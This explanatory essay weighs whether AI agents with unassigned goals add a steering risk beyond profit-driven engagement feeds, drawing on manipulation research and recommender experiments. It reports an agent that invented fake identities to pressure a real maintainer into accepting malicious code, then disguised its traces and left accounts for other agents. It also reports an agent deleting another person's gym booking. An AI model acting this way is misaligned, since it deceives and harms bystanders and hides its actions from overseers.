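# Whether AI agents with their own goals add a risk of steering people beyond corporate profit motives

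## What it means for a system to steer people, and to have goals of its own

Companies that run social media, search engines and online shops influence what people see, buy and believe, using software built for a commercial purpose. Some AI safety researchers expect AI systems that pursue goals no company gave them to become another source of influence. People disagree about whether such systems would add a new kind of risk, more of a familiar one, or no risk beyond what the profit motive already creates.

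A teenager might open a video app for one clip and still be scrolling two hours later. The company behind the app chose watch time as the target, and its ranking software picks the clips it predicts will increase it. Nobody at the company knows the teenager, but the company set the goal and sells the ads shown during those two hours.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines an AI agent as a model connected to tools and designed to act over many steps by itself. The August 2026 *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an agent that tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project during a cybersecurity exercise. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, the agent invented several online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer, who had no part in the exercise, refused.

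The teenager and the maintainer both faced pressure that served an objective other than their own. A company chose the objective behind the pressure on the teenager. The maintainer's case began with a legitimate exercise, and the agent applied pressure without being told to. Does that difference change how dangerous the pressure is, or only how it arose?

### Steering and manipulation

Steering means changing what people believe, want or do in a direction that serves the influencer's objective, whether or not anyone intended it. The term does not imply wrongdoing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster. The program has to change what pupils believe to be useful.

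Manipulation is steering people by deceiving them, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement, which excludes honest persuasion. Carroll and colleagues distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation by whether a person knows about the influence and accepts it. In persuasion the person knows and accepts it, in coercion the person knows but does not accept it, and manipulation depends on the person not knowing. Manipulation often involves falsehoods, but it can also use true statements. For example, someone who wants a friend to miss a flight can describe recent plane crashes that really happened. The line between manipulation and persuasion is sometimes unclear, since a graphic warning about smoking works on the emotions and adds no information, yet does not clearly count as manipulation.

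Definitions of manipulation disagree about what else it requires, and Carroll and colleagues sort them along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. A causal influence diagram makes this idea exact. It has nodes for the system's decisions, the relevant features of the world and the reward, with arrows for cause and effect. If a path runs from a decision, through some feature of a person, to the reward, then the system has an incentive to control that feature. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Evans and Kasirzadeh, a feed at step *x* finds the user in state *s<sub>x</sub>*, shows post *a<sub>x</sub>* and collects reward *r<sub>x</sub>*. If training counts only *r<sub>x</sub>*, the best post is the one that suits the user's current state. If training counts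 the sum *r<sub>x</sub>* + *r<sub>x+1</sub>* + *r<sub>x+2</sub>* and so on, a path also runs from the current post through the user's later states to the later rewards, and the system can sometimes collect more reward by making the user easier to engage. Even with this incentive, a system may not learn to influence people if it has too little data or training to find the behaviour, or if its influence is too weak to raise the reward much.

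Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure, because asking people whether a feed altered their views makes them more likely to say yes. It also has no natural threshold. The teenager knows that the feed exists but probably doesn't know what it maximises, and Carroll and colleagues don't settle which kind of ignorance should count.

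Judging whether a feed harms someone requires a baseline. On one definition, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. But the alternative to a feed could be posts in random order, posts in date order, a competitor's feed or no platform at all, and each gives a different verdict on the same two hours of use. Some covert influence may even do good. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely through inertia.

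### Why intent is the hard axis

Intent would distinguish a system that reliably acts on its incentives from one that manipulates people by chance. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that they are making no claim about minds or moral status, and that attributing intent to a system does not reduce its designers' responsibility.

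It is hard to check whether a language model intends an action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose account Carroll and colleagues review, say roughly that an agent intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and rated the action's expected utility at least as high as that of any alternative. Ashton, drawing on criminal law, asks whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that the action would cause it, and stood to benefit. These criteria depend largely on what the system expects and values, and a language model stores neither in a form that anyone can simply look up.

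A model's answers about an action are weak evidence of what guides the action. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the maintainer episode in simulation. Six of the seven models they tested often went ahead with the attack under conditions where, when questioned separately, they said it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap.

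Leaving intent out of the definition also has a drawback. A system that tries actions at random during training may once hit on one that is covert, harmful and rewarded, and it seems wrong to call that manipulation. Laws differ on this point too. According to Carroll and colleagues, manipulating a financial market requires intent under US law but not under UK law. The definition of manipulation given above doesn't require intent, so it covers a feed that exploits a weakness nobody at the company had noticed, but it also covers some accidents.

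The people behind a system, the system itself, or both may intend to steer someone. In the teenager's case, the people who chose watch time had a plan, but the ranking software may have had none. In the maintainer's case, the agent did the planning, and the people running the exercise planned nothing of the sort. Asking whether "the AI" meant to steer someone therefore also requires asking who else did.

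### Goals without minds

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about goals without invoking consciousness. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it works as its maker designed it, which is how people predict that an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. People work out what it should believe and want given its situation, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People play chess against a computer this way. They cannot trace its circuits, but they can predict its moves well by assuming that it "wants" to win and has "seen" the threat to its queen.

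One objection to the intentional stance is that it applies too widely, since even a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a limiting case, but anyone who knows how the switch works gains nothing by adding a desire. Talk of goals is useful when the simpler description no longer explains the behaviour. A harder objection is that the goal may exist only in the observer's interpretation. Experiments can help address this. Carroll and colleagues cite work by Kenton and co-authors that defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. An investigator can therefore change what an action leads to and observe whether the system changes its behaviour to reach the same outcome.

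As a working definition, then, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that it finds new ways to reach it when the old ones are blocked. This is a matter of degree, and the definition doesn't address whether the system has experiences. The agent in the AISI exercise was fairly goal-directed: after someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A simple feed is less so, because a model that only predicts the next click doesn't look for ways around obstacles. But engineers retrain the feed and keep only the versions that perform better, and Carroll and colleagues note that this process can itself push towards long-term strategies that raise profits. For a feed, the goal-directed system may therefore be the software and the company together.

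### Three senses of "its own goals"

The claim that an AI system has goals of its own can be weak or very strong, depending on what people mean by it, and evidence for a weak version proves little about a strong one.

In the weakest sense, a system has goals of its own when it pursues an assigned goal by means nobody approved. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at Harvard, calls this "genie-like behavior" in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which mentions media reports of an agent in Australia. Its user wanted a place in an early gym class, and the agent reportedly broke into the gym's system and removed another person's booking. This was not strictly steering, because the agent changed a database rather than anyone's mind. It would have been steering if the agent had persuaded the other person to give up the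 place. The pressure on the maintainer is another example of this weakest sense, since AISI reported that the agent acted to complete its assigned task.

Descriptions of that incident show how easily these senses are confused. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the model's developer, said the model was not pursuing goals of its own and stayed on its assignment throughout. AISI (2026), which uses "alignment" to mean that a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given, treated the same conduct as an alignment failure. The two statements are compatible because the operator set the final goal, but nobody gave the model the subgoal of winning over a stranger by fraud.

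A stronger claim is that the system learned a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which systems with perfect training scores did this. Suppose a company trains an assistant on customers' ratings, hoping for helpfulness, and the assistant learns to seek approval. No one can tell the two goals apart while honest help pleases customers, but the goals call for different answers when the truth would disappoint. To show that a system has learned such a goal, an investigator needs cases where it pursues that goal at the expense of the assigned one. The maintainer episode is not such a case, because everything the agent did served the assignment.

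The strongest claim is that a goal persists across tasks. An assistant with such a goal might bias its advice towards keeping itself in use, whether it was booking travel, editing a report or comparing software. This is probably what most people imagine an AI with an agenda to be, and it is the hardest claim to establish, because it requires finding the same tendency in otherwise unrelated tasks. In the AISI exercise, an agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents, and later agents found and used them. This is close to evidence of a persistent goal but not sufficient, because the agents were all working on the same challenge, which explains their cooperation well enough.

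The term "unassigned goal" covers all of these. It means an objective or subgoal that a system pursues although no developer, operator or user asked for it or would endorse it. If an assistant discovers that flattery keeps subscribers and the company is pleased when it finds out, the goal does not count as unassigned, because the company endorses it.

### Holding capability fixed

Arguments about feeds and rogue agents usually compare systems that differ in both their abilities and the source of their goals. An agent can converse, plan, use tools and open accounts, while a feed can only choose what to show. Only the feed's goal comes from a company. Varying abilities and goal source independently gives four cases.

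| | Firm-set goal | Unassigned goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranking system** | A feed orders clips to raise watch time, as the company asked | A feed learns to make its users' tastes more predictable because predictable users are easier to engage, which nobody asked for |
| **AI agent** | A sales agent talks customers into dearer subscriptions, as the company asked | An agent invents identities to pressure a stranger into approving its code |

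The teenager is in the top left and the maintainer in the bottom right, so comparing them directly mixes the effect of a more capable system with the effect of where the goal came from. Only a comparison within a row, where capability is the same, shows the effect of the goal's source.

Write *R* for the expected harm from steering in each case. The whole gap between the corners breaks into two parts:

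*R*(agent, unassigned) − *R*(feed, firm-set) = [*R*(agent, firm-set) − *R*(feed, firm-set)] + [*R*(agent, unassigned) − *R*(agent, firm-set)]

The difference in harm between a feed whose goal a company sets and an AI agent whose goal nobody assigned has two parts. The first is the harm that better tools add while the company still sets the goal, and the second is the harm that comes from changing the goal's source. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company's feed does 10 units of harm, an agent with a company-set goal does 40, and an agent with an unassigned goal does 50. The difference is then 40 units, of which 30 come from capability and 10 from the goal's source. People who think the danger is the profit motive with better tools expect the second part to be small. It could even be negative, since a company that wants to manipulate people may do so more thoroughly than an agent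 that happens on manipulation. People who regard a goal nobody chose as a new problem expect the second part to be large, or to grow as systems become more able.

The figures for the right-hand column also don't measure how often systems fall into that column. If a deployed agent has an unassigned goal with probability *p*, the expected addition is *p* times the second bracket, and *p* is unknown. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, but it had deliberately opened internet access and switched off safety filters, and it says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

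Capability is harder to hold fixed in practice than in theory. It must include skill, access, the number of people reached and what the system knows about them. A weak system may also be unable to make the roundabout plans in which unassigned subgoals appear, so differences in capability and in goals tend to occur together.

### Three tests for a difference in kind

A larger second bracket would show more risk, but not necessarily a different kind of risk that the remedies for corporate steering would miss. Three questions bear on whether the risk is different in this way.

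Removing the profit motive would mostly stop the steering in the teenager's case, because a company that earned nothing from attention would have little reason to maximise it. But a charity that ranked its videos by watch time would hold the teenager just as long, so part of the harm comes from the measure, regardless of who owns the service. In the maintainer's case, removing the profit motive seems clearly not to be enough, since the pressure occurred in an exercise run by a public institute with nothing to sell. A critic can still argue that commercial developers compete to build agents that persist at hard tasks, and AISI lists persistence as one of the causes. The profit motive can therefore influence how a system is developed even if it is absent when the system steers someone.

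We can ask whether the firm would want the steering stopped if it knew about it. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. A platform that learns its feed is holding teenagers for two hours has less reason to intervene, because that is what the feed is meant to do. But platforms don't want all the steering their software does. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommender companies have had to push angry posts and clickbait down the rankings. Steering of that sort is close to the unassigned column even though no agent is involved. One weakness of this test is that a firm can arrange not to know. Carroll and colleagues observe that proof of manipulation would damage the company, which is one reason outside researchers rarely get permission to look for it.

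Law, markets and staff can put pressure on the people who decide how a system steers its users. When people at a company choose an engagement target, a regulator can fine the company, customers and advertisers can leave, and employees can object or talk to the press. The people who chose the target can then change it. If no one assigned the goal, there is no one to deter from choosing it. A fine still gives the company reason to monitor its agents, restrict them or switch them off, and that may be enough. However, the fine is only as effective as the company's ability to find the goal and train it out, which no penalty can provide immediately.

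## How engagement-driven platforms already steer behaviour

Facebook, TikTok and X each hold far more posts than anyone could read, so their software has to choose which to show first. It mostly ranks posts by an engagement objective, a measurable target such as clicks, watch time or return visits. The companies earn money by showing ads among the posts, and longer visits leave room for more ads. Any risk from AI agents would be in addition to the steering these platforms already do.

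### The engagement loop

The platform first logs what each person taps, watches, skips and replies to, and how long they pause. Engineers use these logs to train a model that predicts how a particular person will react to a particular post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

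The software then combines the predictions into one score for each post and puts the highest scores at the top:

score(*u*, *i*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>* × *p<sub>k</sub>*(*u*, *i*)

Here *p<sub>k</sub>*(*u*, *i*) is the model's estimate, from data, of the probability that person *u* will take action *k* on post *i*. The company chooses the weight *w<sub>k</sub>* based on how much it values that action.

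Suppose the model predicts that one person will like a calm post about a new bus route fairly often but seldom reply to it, and predicts the reverse for an angry post about the route. A like has a weight of 1. The figures are invented.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calm post** | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
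| **Angry post** | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The calm post ranks first when a reply counts the same as a like, but the angry post overtakes it once a reply counts more than three times as much. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting to promote anger. A manager might raise the weight on replies because conversation seems healthier than silent scrolling.

The platform also sells the person's attention, usually in an automatic auction while the page loads. In a common design, the software multiplies each advertiser's bid for a click by the predicted chance that this person will click. A $2 bid with a 1% chance of a click is worth 2 cents to the platform, so it loses to a 50-cent bid with a 6% chance, which is worth 3 cents. Selling access to people selected by predictions from data on their behaviour is called surveillance advertising. Better predictions raise the platform's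 income even if the ads don't change what anyone thinks.

Finally, the platform records how the person responded and retrains its models on the new data. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes this as a loop from behaviour to data to algorithm to exposure and back to behaviour. She argues that the loop favours quick, emotional reactions because they are more frequent and consistent than considered judgements, and so easier to predict.

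This kind of loop can also amplify chance differences. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose among songs by unknown artists, with the songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but the winners varied between identical copies of the experiment, and a song's quality was a poor predictor of its popularity. The ranking wasn't personalised and didn't use a model of anyone's mind.

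### Does the business sell changed behaviour?

The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff gave the best-known account of this business in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that companies collect far more behavioural data than they need to run their services, turn it into predictions and sell the predictions to other businesses. The surest way to make a prediction come true is to influence the person to do what was predicted. Competition therefore pushes companies from predicting behaviour towards changing it, and on this view advertisers are ultimately buying changed behaviour.

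The writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow replied in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff accepts too many of the industry's sales claims. Much targeting only finds people who were already likely to buy, which helps advertisers but hardly changes those people. Doctorow thinks monopoly explains more of these companies' power. If nearly everyone uses one search engine, its first result influences many people without any special persuasion technique. If all of someone's friends are on one network, they stay even when the feed is unpleasant.

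Experiments on advertising give the critics some support. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis reported in 2015 that when eBay stopped buying search ads for its own name, nearly all the people who would have clicked them arrived through unpaid links instead. This is an easy case for the critics, since people who type "eBay" already want eBay. But *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram and also found no effect on various political attitudes.

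Small effects can still support a large business. If ten million people see an ad that raises the chance of a purchase by a tenth of a percentage point, it produces 10,000 extra purchases. Zuboff could therefore be right about what companies try to sell even if the average person barely responds.

Monopoly may also worsen the effects of engagement ranking, because users with nowhere else to go will stay even if the service annoys them. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates people who play a cooperation game with their neighbours and look for a new neighbour when one cheats them. Each replacement counts as engagement. A recommender that always suggested cheats produced the most replacements, because only dissatisfied people needed new neighbours. Competition between recommenders generally left the simulated society better off than engagement maximisers did.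 The model is far too simple to show how much competition would help on a real platform, but it shows how an engagement measure can rise because a service is failing its users.

### What engagement ranking selects

A feed may contain many angry tweets because of its ranking or because of the accounts a person chose to follow, and these causes are hard to separate. To do so, Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 users in the United States and used a browser extension to collect two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that the engagement ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

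Tweets selected by the engagement ranking expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations of the chronological feed's ratings. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading the engagement-ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side.

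Participants wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted the political ones less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking catered to users' behaviour more than their stated preferences, particularly in politics.

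Ranking a feed by what people say they want can make it more pleasant but also more one-sided. When the researchers re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets by each participant's stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, mainly because the new order removed tweets from political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

The audit may understate the effect of ranking, because earlier recommendations had influenced whom people followed and what authors wrote. But the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one instead of scrolling past them. The audit also measured feelings immediately after reading, and those feelings may fade.

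### Do feeds change people?

During the 2020 US election, Meta let outside researchers change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In separate experiments, they restored chronological order, reduced reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources and removed political ads. According to Stray and colleagues, these changes had no detectable effect on various political attitudes, including polarisation. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) notes that showing fewer like-minded sources also did not reduce extremist attitudes, although researchers had predicted it would.

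These results count against the idea that feeds easily control people's politics, but they don't show that feeds have no influence. The experiments on feed order measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the change, which may be too soon to see an effect. They also changed only some users' feeds, and *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and reshared. An experiment on individual users cannot measure how politicians and publishers change what they write to suit the ranking.

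Another possibility is that years of ranked feeds had already affected users, so switching the ranking off came too late. An experiment on X tested this by switching ranking on for some users and off for others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Some had previously used the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

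*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that users engaged more and became more conservative on some questions after researchers switched them from the chronological to the algorithmic feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the opposite direction.

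Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional news outlets. People who saw its recommendations began to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. A ranking algorithm can therefore affect what people see even after they stop using it, because it changes which accounts they follow.

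The experiment doesn't show whether anyone at X wanted the conservative tilt. It could have come from a deliberate choice, from weights that happened to favour activists, or from what conservative users were posting and sharing at the time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) notes that neither switch changed partisanship or affective polarisation (hostility between supporters of opposing parties).

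Other experiments have reduced affective polarisation by re-ranking people's feeds. Piccardi and co-authors used a browser extension to move polarising posts down people's X feeds. Stray and colleagues report that after ten days, the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party had shrunk by 2.1 degrees on a 100-point scale.

Stray and colleagues then ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 desktop users either to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion. Another did this and moved down insults and outrage. The other three added news from credible sources, showed political posts likely to interest both parties, or showed posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.

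On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between the parties fell by about 1.5 degrees. That is a small change, but it equals about two and a half years of growth at the average rate of the past few decades, 0.6 degrees a year. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

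In the experiment, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so the business model doesn't always require the most divisive feed. This is some evidence that part of the harm comes from poorly chosen metrics, which a company could change at little cost. But the experiment covered only desktop use and did not measure how advertisers would respond.

All these experiments concern politics, so they provide little evidence about other possible effects of feeds, such as compulsive use, which was at issue in the 2026 verdicts against Meta and YouTube. Lerman reports that reviews of many studies consistently link heavier use of digital platforms with worse mental health, but researchers still dispute whether the platforms are the cause.

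### When a recommender gains by changing its users

A ranking system can also learn a strategy that nobody asked for. Developers can train one with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. If the reward is long-run engagement, the system can collect more of it by making people easier to engage, as in the earlier example of a feed that counts later rewards.

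Suppose a woman with moderate political views visits a feed twice. On her first visit, the system can show her either a local news story that suits her current interests or an inflammatory post from her political opponents. In this invented example, the inflammatory post is less likely to get a click, but it leaves her angry and eager for posts from her own side.

| First post | First visit | Second visit | Expected clicks |
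|---|---|---|---|
| **Local news story** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Inflammatory post** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

A system that counts only the current visit shows the local story, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. A system that counts both visits equally shows the inflammatory post, because 1.2 is more than 1.0. A system that multiplies the second visit's clicks by a discount factor γ prefers the inflammatory post when 0.3 + 0.9γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is when γ is above 0.5. The company asked only for clicks over time, and the system made her angrier to get them because anger made her more predictable.

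*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave a general name to the way a system can change its own task. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes the data it later receives. A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning more about its users, or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. The shift isn't always bad. An effective collision alarm also changes its own data, because drivers who hear it avoid crashing.

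Their paper distinguishes incentives that exist from incentives a system can learn to act on. Training a system to maximise only its immediate reward is supposed to keep it from learning to act on the incentive to change users. The researchers tested how reliable this is with a small game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A program that maximises only its immediate reward should therefore defect every time.

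Ordinary learning programs did so. The researchers then added an outer training process that ran many programs side by side and regularly replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. In large populations, the programs often cooperated with their future selves because the outer process selected for long-term results, even though each program still learned only from its current reward. Platforms that keep only their best-performing feeds may also select for long-term results, but the experiment did not test that.

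Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing a topic made users more interested in it, and users who disliked their recommendations came back less often. The same outer process made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. This extra change appeared only when the recommender was right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that a system must be fairly capable to produce it. The researchers designed the simulated users' interests to change, so they showed only that a training method can speed up that change. A remedy that moved programs between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own influence, worked in the small game but not in the news service.

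Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a strategy that looks more deliberate. In user tampering, a recommender influences someone's opinions as part of a policy for raising long-term engagement. They test for this by considering whether the system would make different recommendations if the same training had taken place in a world where recommendations could not change anyone's preferences. If so, the system is exploiting its influence on people. If its recommendations would be the same, it passes the test, even if its users happen to change.

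In their simulation, a recommender suggested thirty posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side. The recommender received rewards for clicks and no information about polarisation.

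The trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session with left-wing users identifying what they liked. During the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, even though they seldom clicked on them. It then switched to left-wing posts, which these users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this polarising strategy on centrists, because it could not influence them that way. The pattern also appeared with types of user absent from its training.

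In this simulation, a much simpler recommender earned a similar reward by choosing sources at random for the first third of the session and then keeping to whichever had done best. The polarising strategy therefore brought little extra engagement, yet the system repeatedly learned it when Kasirzadeh and Evans reran the training. A company that looked only at its engagement figures might not notice which strategy its system had learned.

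Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how far a recommender system shifts the preferences of simulated users. They represented preferences as directions on a circle and made users more predictable, and so easier to engage, in some directions than in others. A recommender trained for long-run engagement scored 7.49, against 5.71 for a short-sighted one, and pushed users' preferences strongly towards one region of the circle.

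The researchers then scored users' choices against their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender scored 1.99 and the long-run one −0.08, so the long-run recommender's users ended up with items they would not originally have valued. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less, so short-sightedness was only a partial protection.

Carroll and colleagues also trained a long-run recommender with a penalty for moving users away from their initial preferences and from the preferences they would develop under random recommendations. The score by initial preferences rose to 6.21, while engagement fell to 5.28, about 30% below the unpenalised system. Neither set of preferences is a fully satisfactory reference point, because people have good reasons to change their minds and random recommendations also influence them. At least in this simulation, a company that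 adopted the penalty would also give up some of the engagement it sells.

Making users more predictable serves a target that the company's staff chose, but it is an unassigned goal if they would reject the strategy once they understood it. Training chatbots on user feedback can create the same incentive.

### Evidence from real platforms

Several conditions for this behaviour exist outside simulation. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube, Meta and others in which reinforcement learning for recommendation brought significant gains in real use. The X experiment showed that recommendations can cause an auto-induced shift by changing whom people follow, and therefore what data the platform later receives about them.

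However, none of this shows that a working recommender chose posts because of how they would change its users. X's algorithm might have promoted activists simply because people were likely to click on them at the time, with the new follows as a side effect. Telling the two apart would require comparing the system with one trained as though recommendations had no effect on preferences, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's test. The field experiments cannot settle the question because they only compared how different feeds affected people. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. They also noted that their simulation was designed so that a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to influence preferences, and that real settings might differ.

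## The argument that corporations are already agents with harmful goals

When a feed makes people angrier because angry people click more, the harm begins with a target that a company chose. Some writers conclude that the company is itself a powerful agent with the wrong goal, and that people who fear future AI systems are describing something that already exists. In full, the argument runs as follows:

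1. Corporations pursue profit, and they go on pursuing it when their staff and managers change.
2. They can do things that no individual could do, such as designing an airliner.
3. They influence what very large numbers of people see, buy and believe.
4. Profit is not the same as human welfare, so this influence sometimes harms people.
5. An AI system whose goals differ from ours would therefore be a familiar kind of problem.
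6. Corporations exist and such AI systems do not, so attention belongs on corporations.

The critics mostly accept the first four steps. They dispute whether an AI system would resemble a corporation closely enough for step 5 to hold, and whether step 6 would follow even if it did.

### How writers developed the comparison

Tim Maly made an early version of the argument in *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (Quiet Babylon, 2013), a quick sketch with many caveats. He was responding to a thought experiment in which people press a button whenever an AI gives a correct answer. The AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and set up a faster way of pressing the button. Maly suggested that the profit motive might work similarly. For a long time companies made money mainly by producing things people wanted, so profit was a fairly good stand-in for human benefit.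 Once companies were strong enough to reshape the world to suit themselves, they had other ways to make money. On this view, a goal can look harmless for decades because whoever pursues it is too weak to do so in harmful ways.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argued that corporations lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether their course of action is a good idea. He compared them to Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Managers are presumably capable of insight, but Chiang thought they don't stop their companies because capitalism doesn't reward them for using it and teaches them to accept the market's judgement of what is good. He thought that technology billionaires imagine ruthless AI because they run ruthless companies, and he worried more about the power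 of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about such AI. As evidence of Facebook's real goal, he pointed out that it sold no version without ads. Meta began selling one in Europe in 2023, under pressure from regulators.

In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the science fiction writer Stross (2018) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and applied the AI safety concept of an instrumental subgoal to them. Companies may exist to brew beer or sell life insurance, but they all share the subgoal of revenue, because a company without it goes bust or is taken over by a stronger one. Individual employees matter little to this process, because a company can replace anyone who stops doing the assigned job, including the chief executive. Stross traced much of the harm online to a decision in the mid-1990s to pay for the public web with advertising. He thought a corporation does more than maximise one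 thing, since it also expands into new areas and serves the wishes of whoever runs it.

Stross was also pessimistic about outside control. Regulators recruit people from the industry they oversee because few others understand it, and technology often changes before new rules are in place. The European Union's requirement for cookie notices took effect in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track visitors.

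Bruce Schneier applied the comparison to AI assistants in 2023 and revised his argument two years later. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025) says that people treat online services as agents working for them, when the services are double agents that also secretly work for the companies that own them. A chatbot may recommend a hotel because it is the best deal or because the hotel paid the chatbot's owner. Schneier expects AI to make this problem worse because people will talk to an assistant in ordinary language, come to think of it as a friend, and give it access to most of their lives so it can help them. In many situations, they will also have no real alternative to relying on it. A shorter version of *AI and Trust* proposes that the company controlling an assistant should have a legal duty to act in the user's best interests, as a doctor or lawyer does.

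Schneier's double agent has a goal set by a company. It is more dangerous than a feed because it is more capable and people trust it more. His argument is a reason to expect much more harm from better tools, but it does not show whether a goal that no one assigned would add to that harm. An assistant with such a goal might hide it from the company as well as from the user.

### What the comparison can prove

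The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that markets and AI systems can both pursue a narrow goal while ignoring other things people value. He noted that the people at Facebook know offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. However, he objected to using the resemblance as evidence that AI is safe. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in important ways, he argued, but nobody concludes that such plants are impossible. He also rejected the claim that the fear of AI came from Silicon Valley, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed the theory behind it before technology billionaires took it up.

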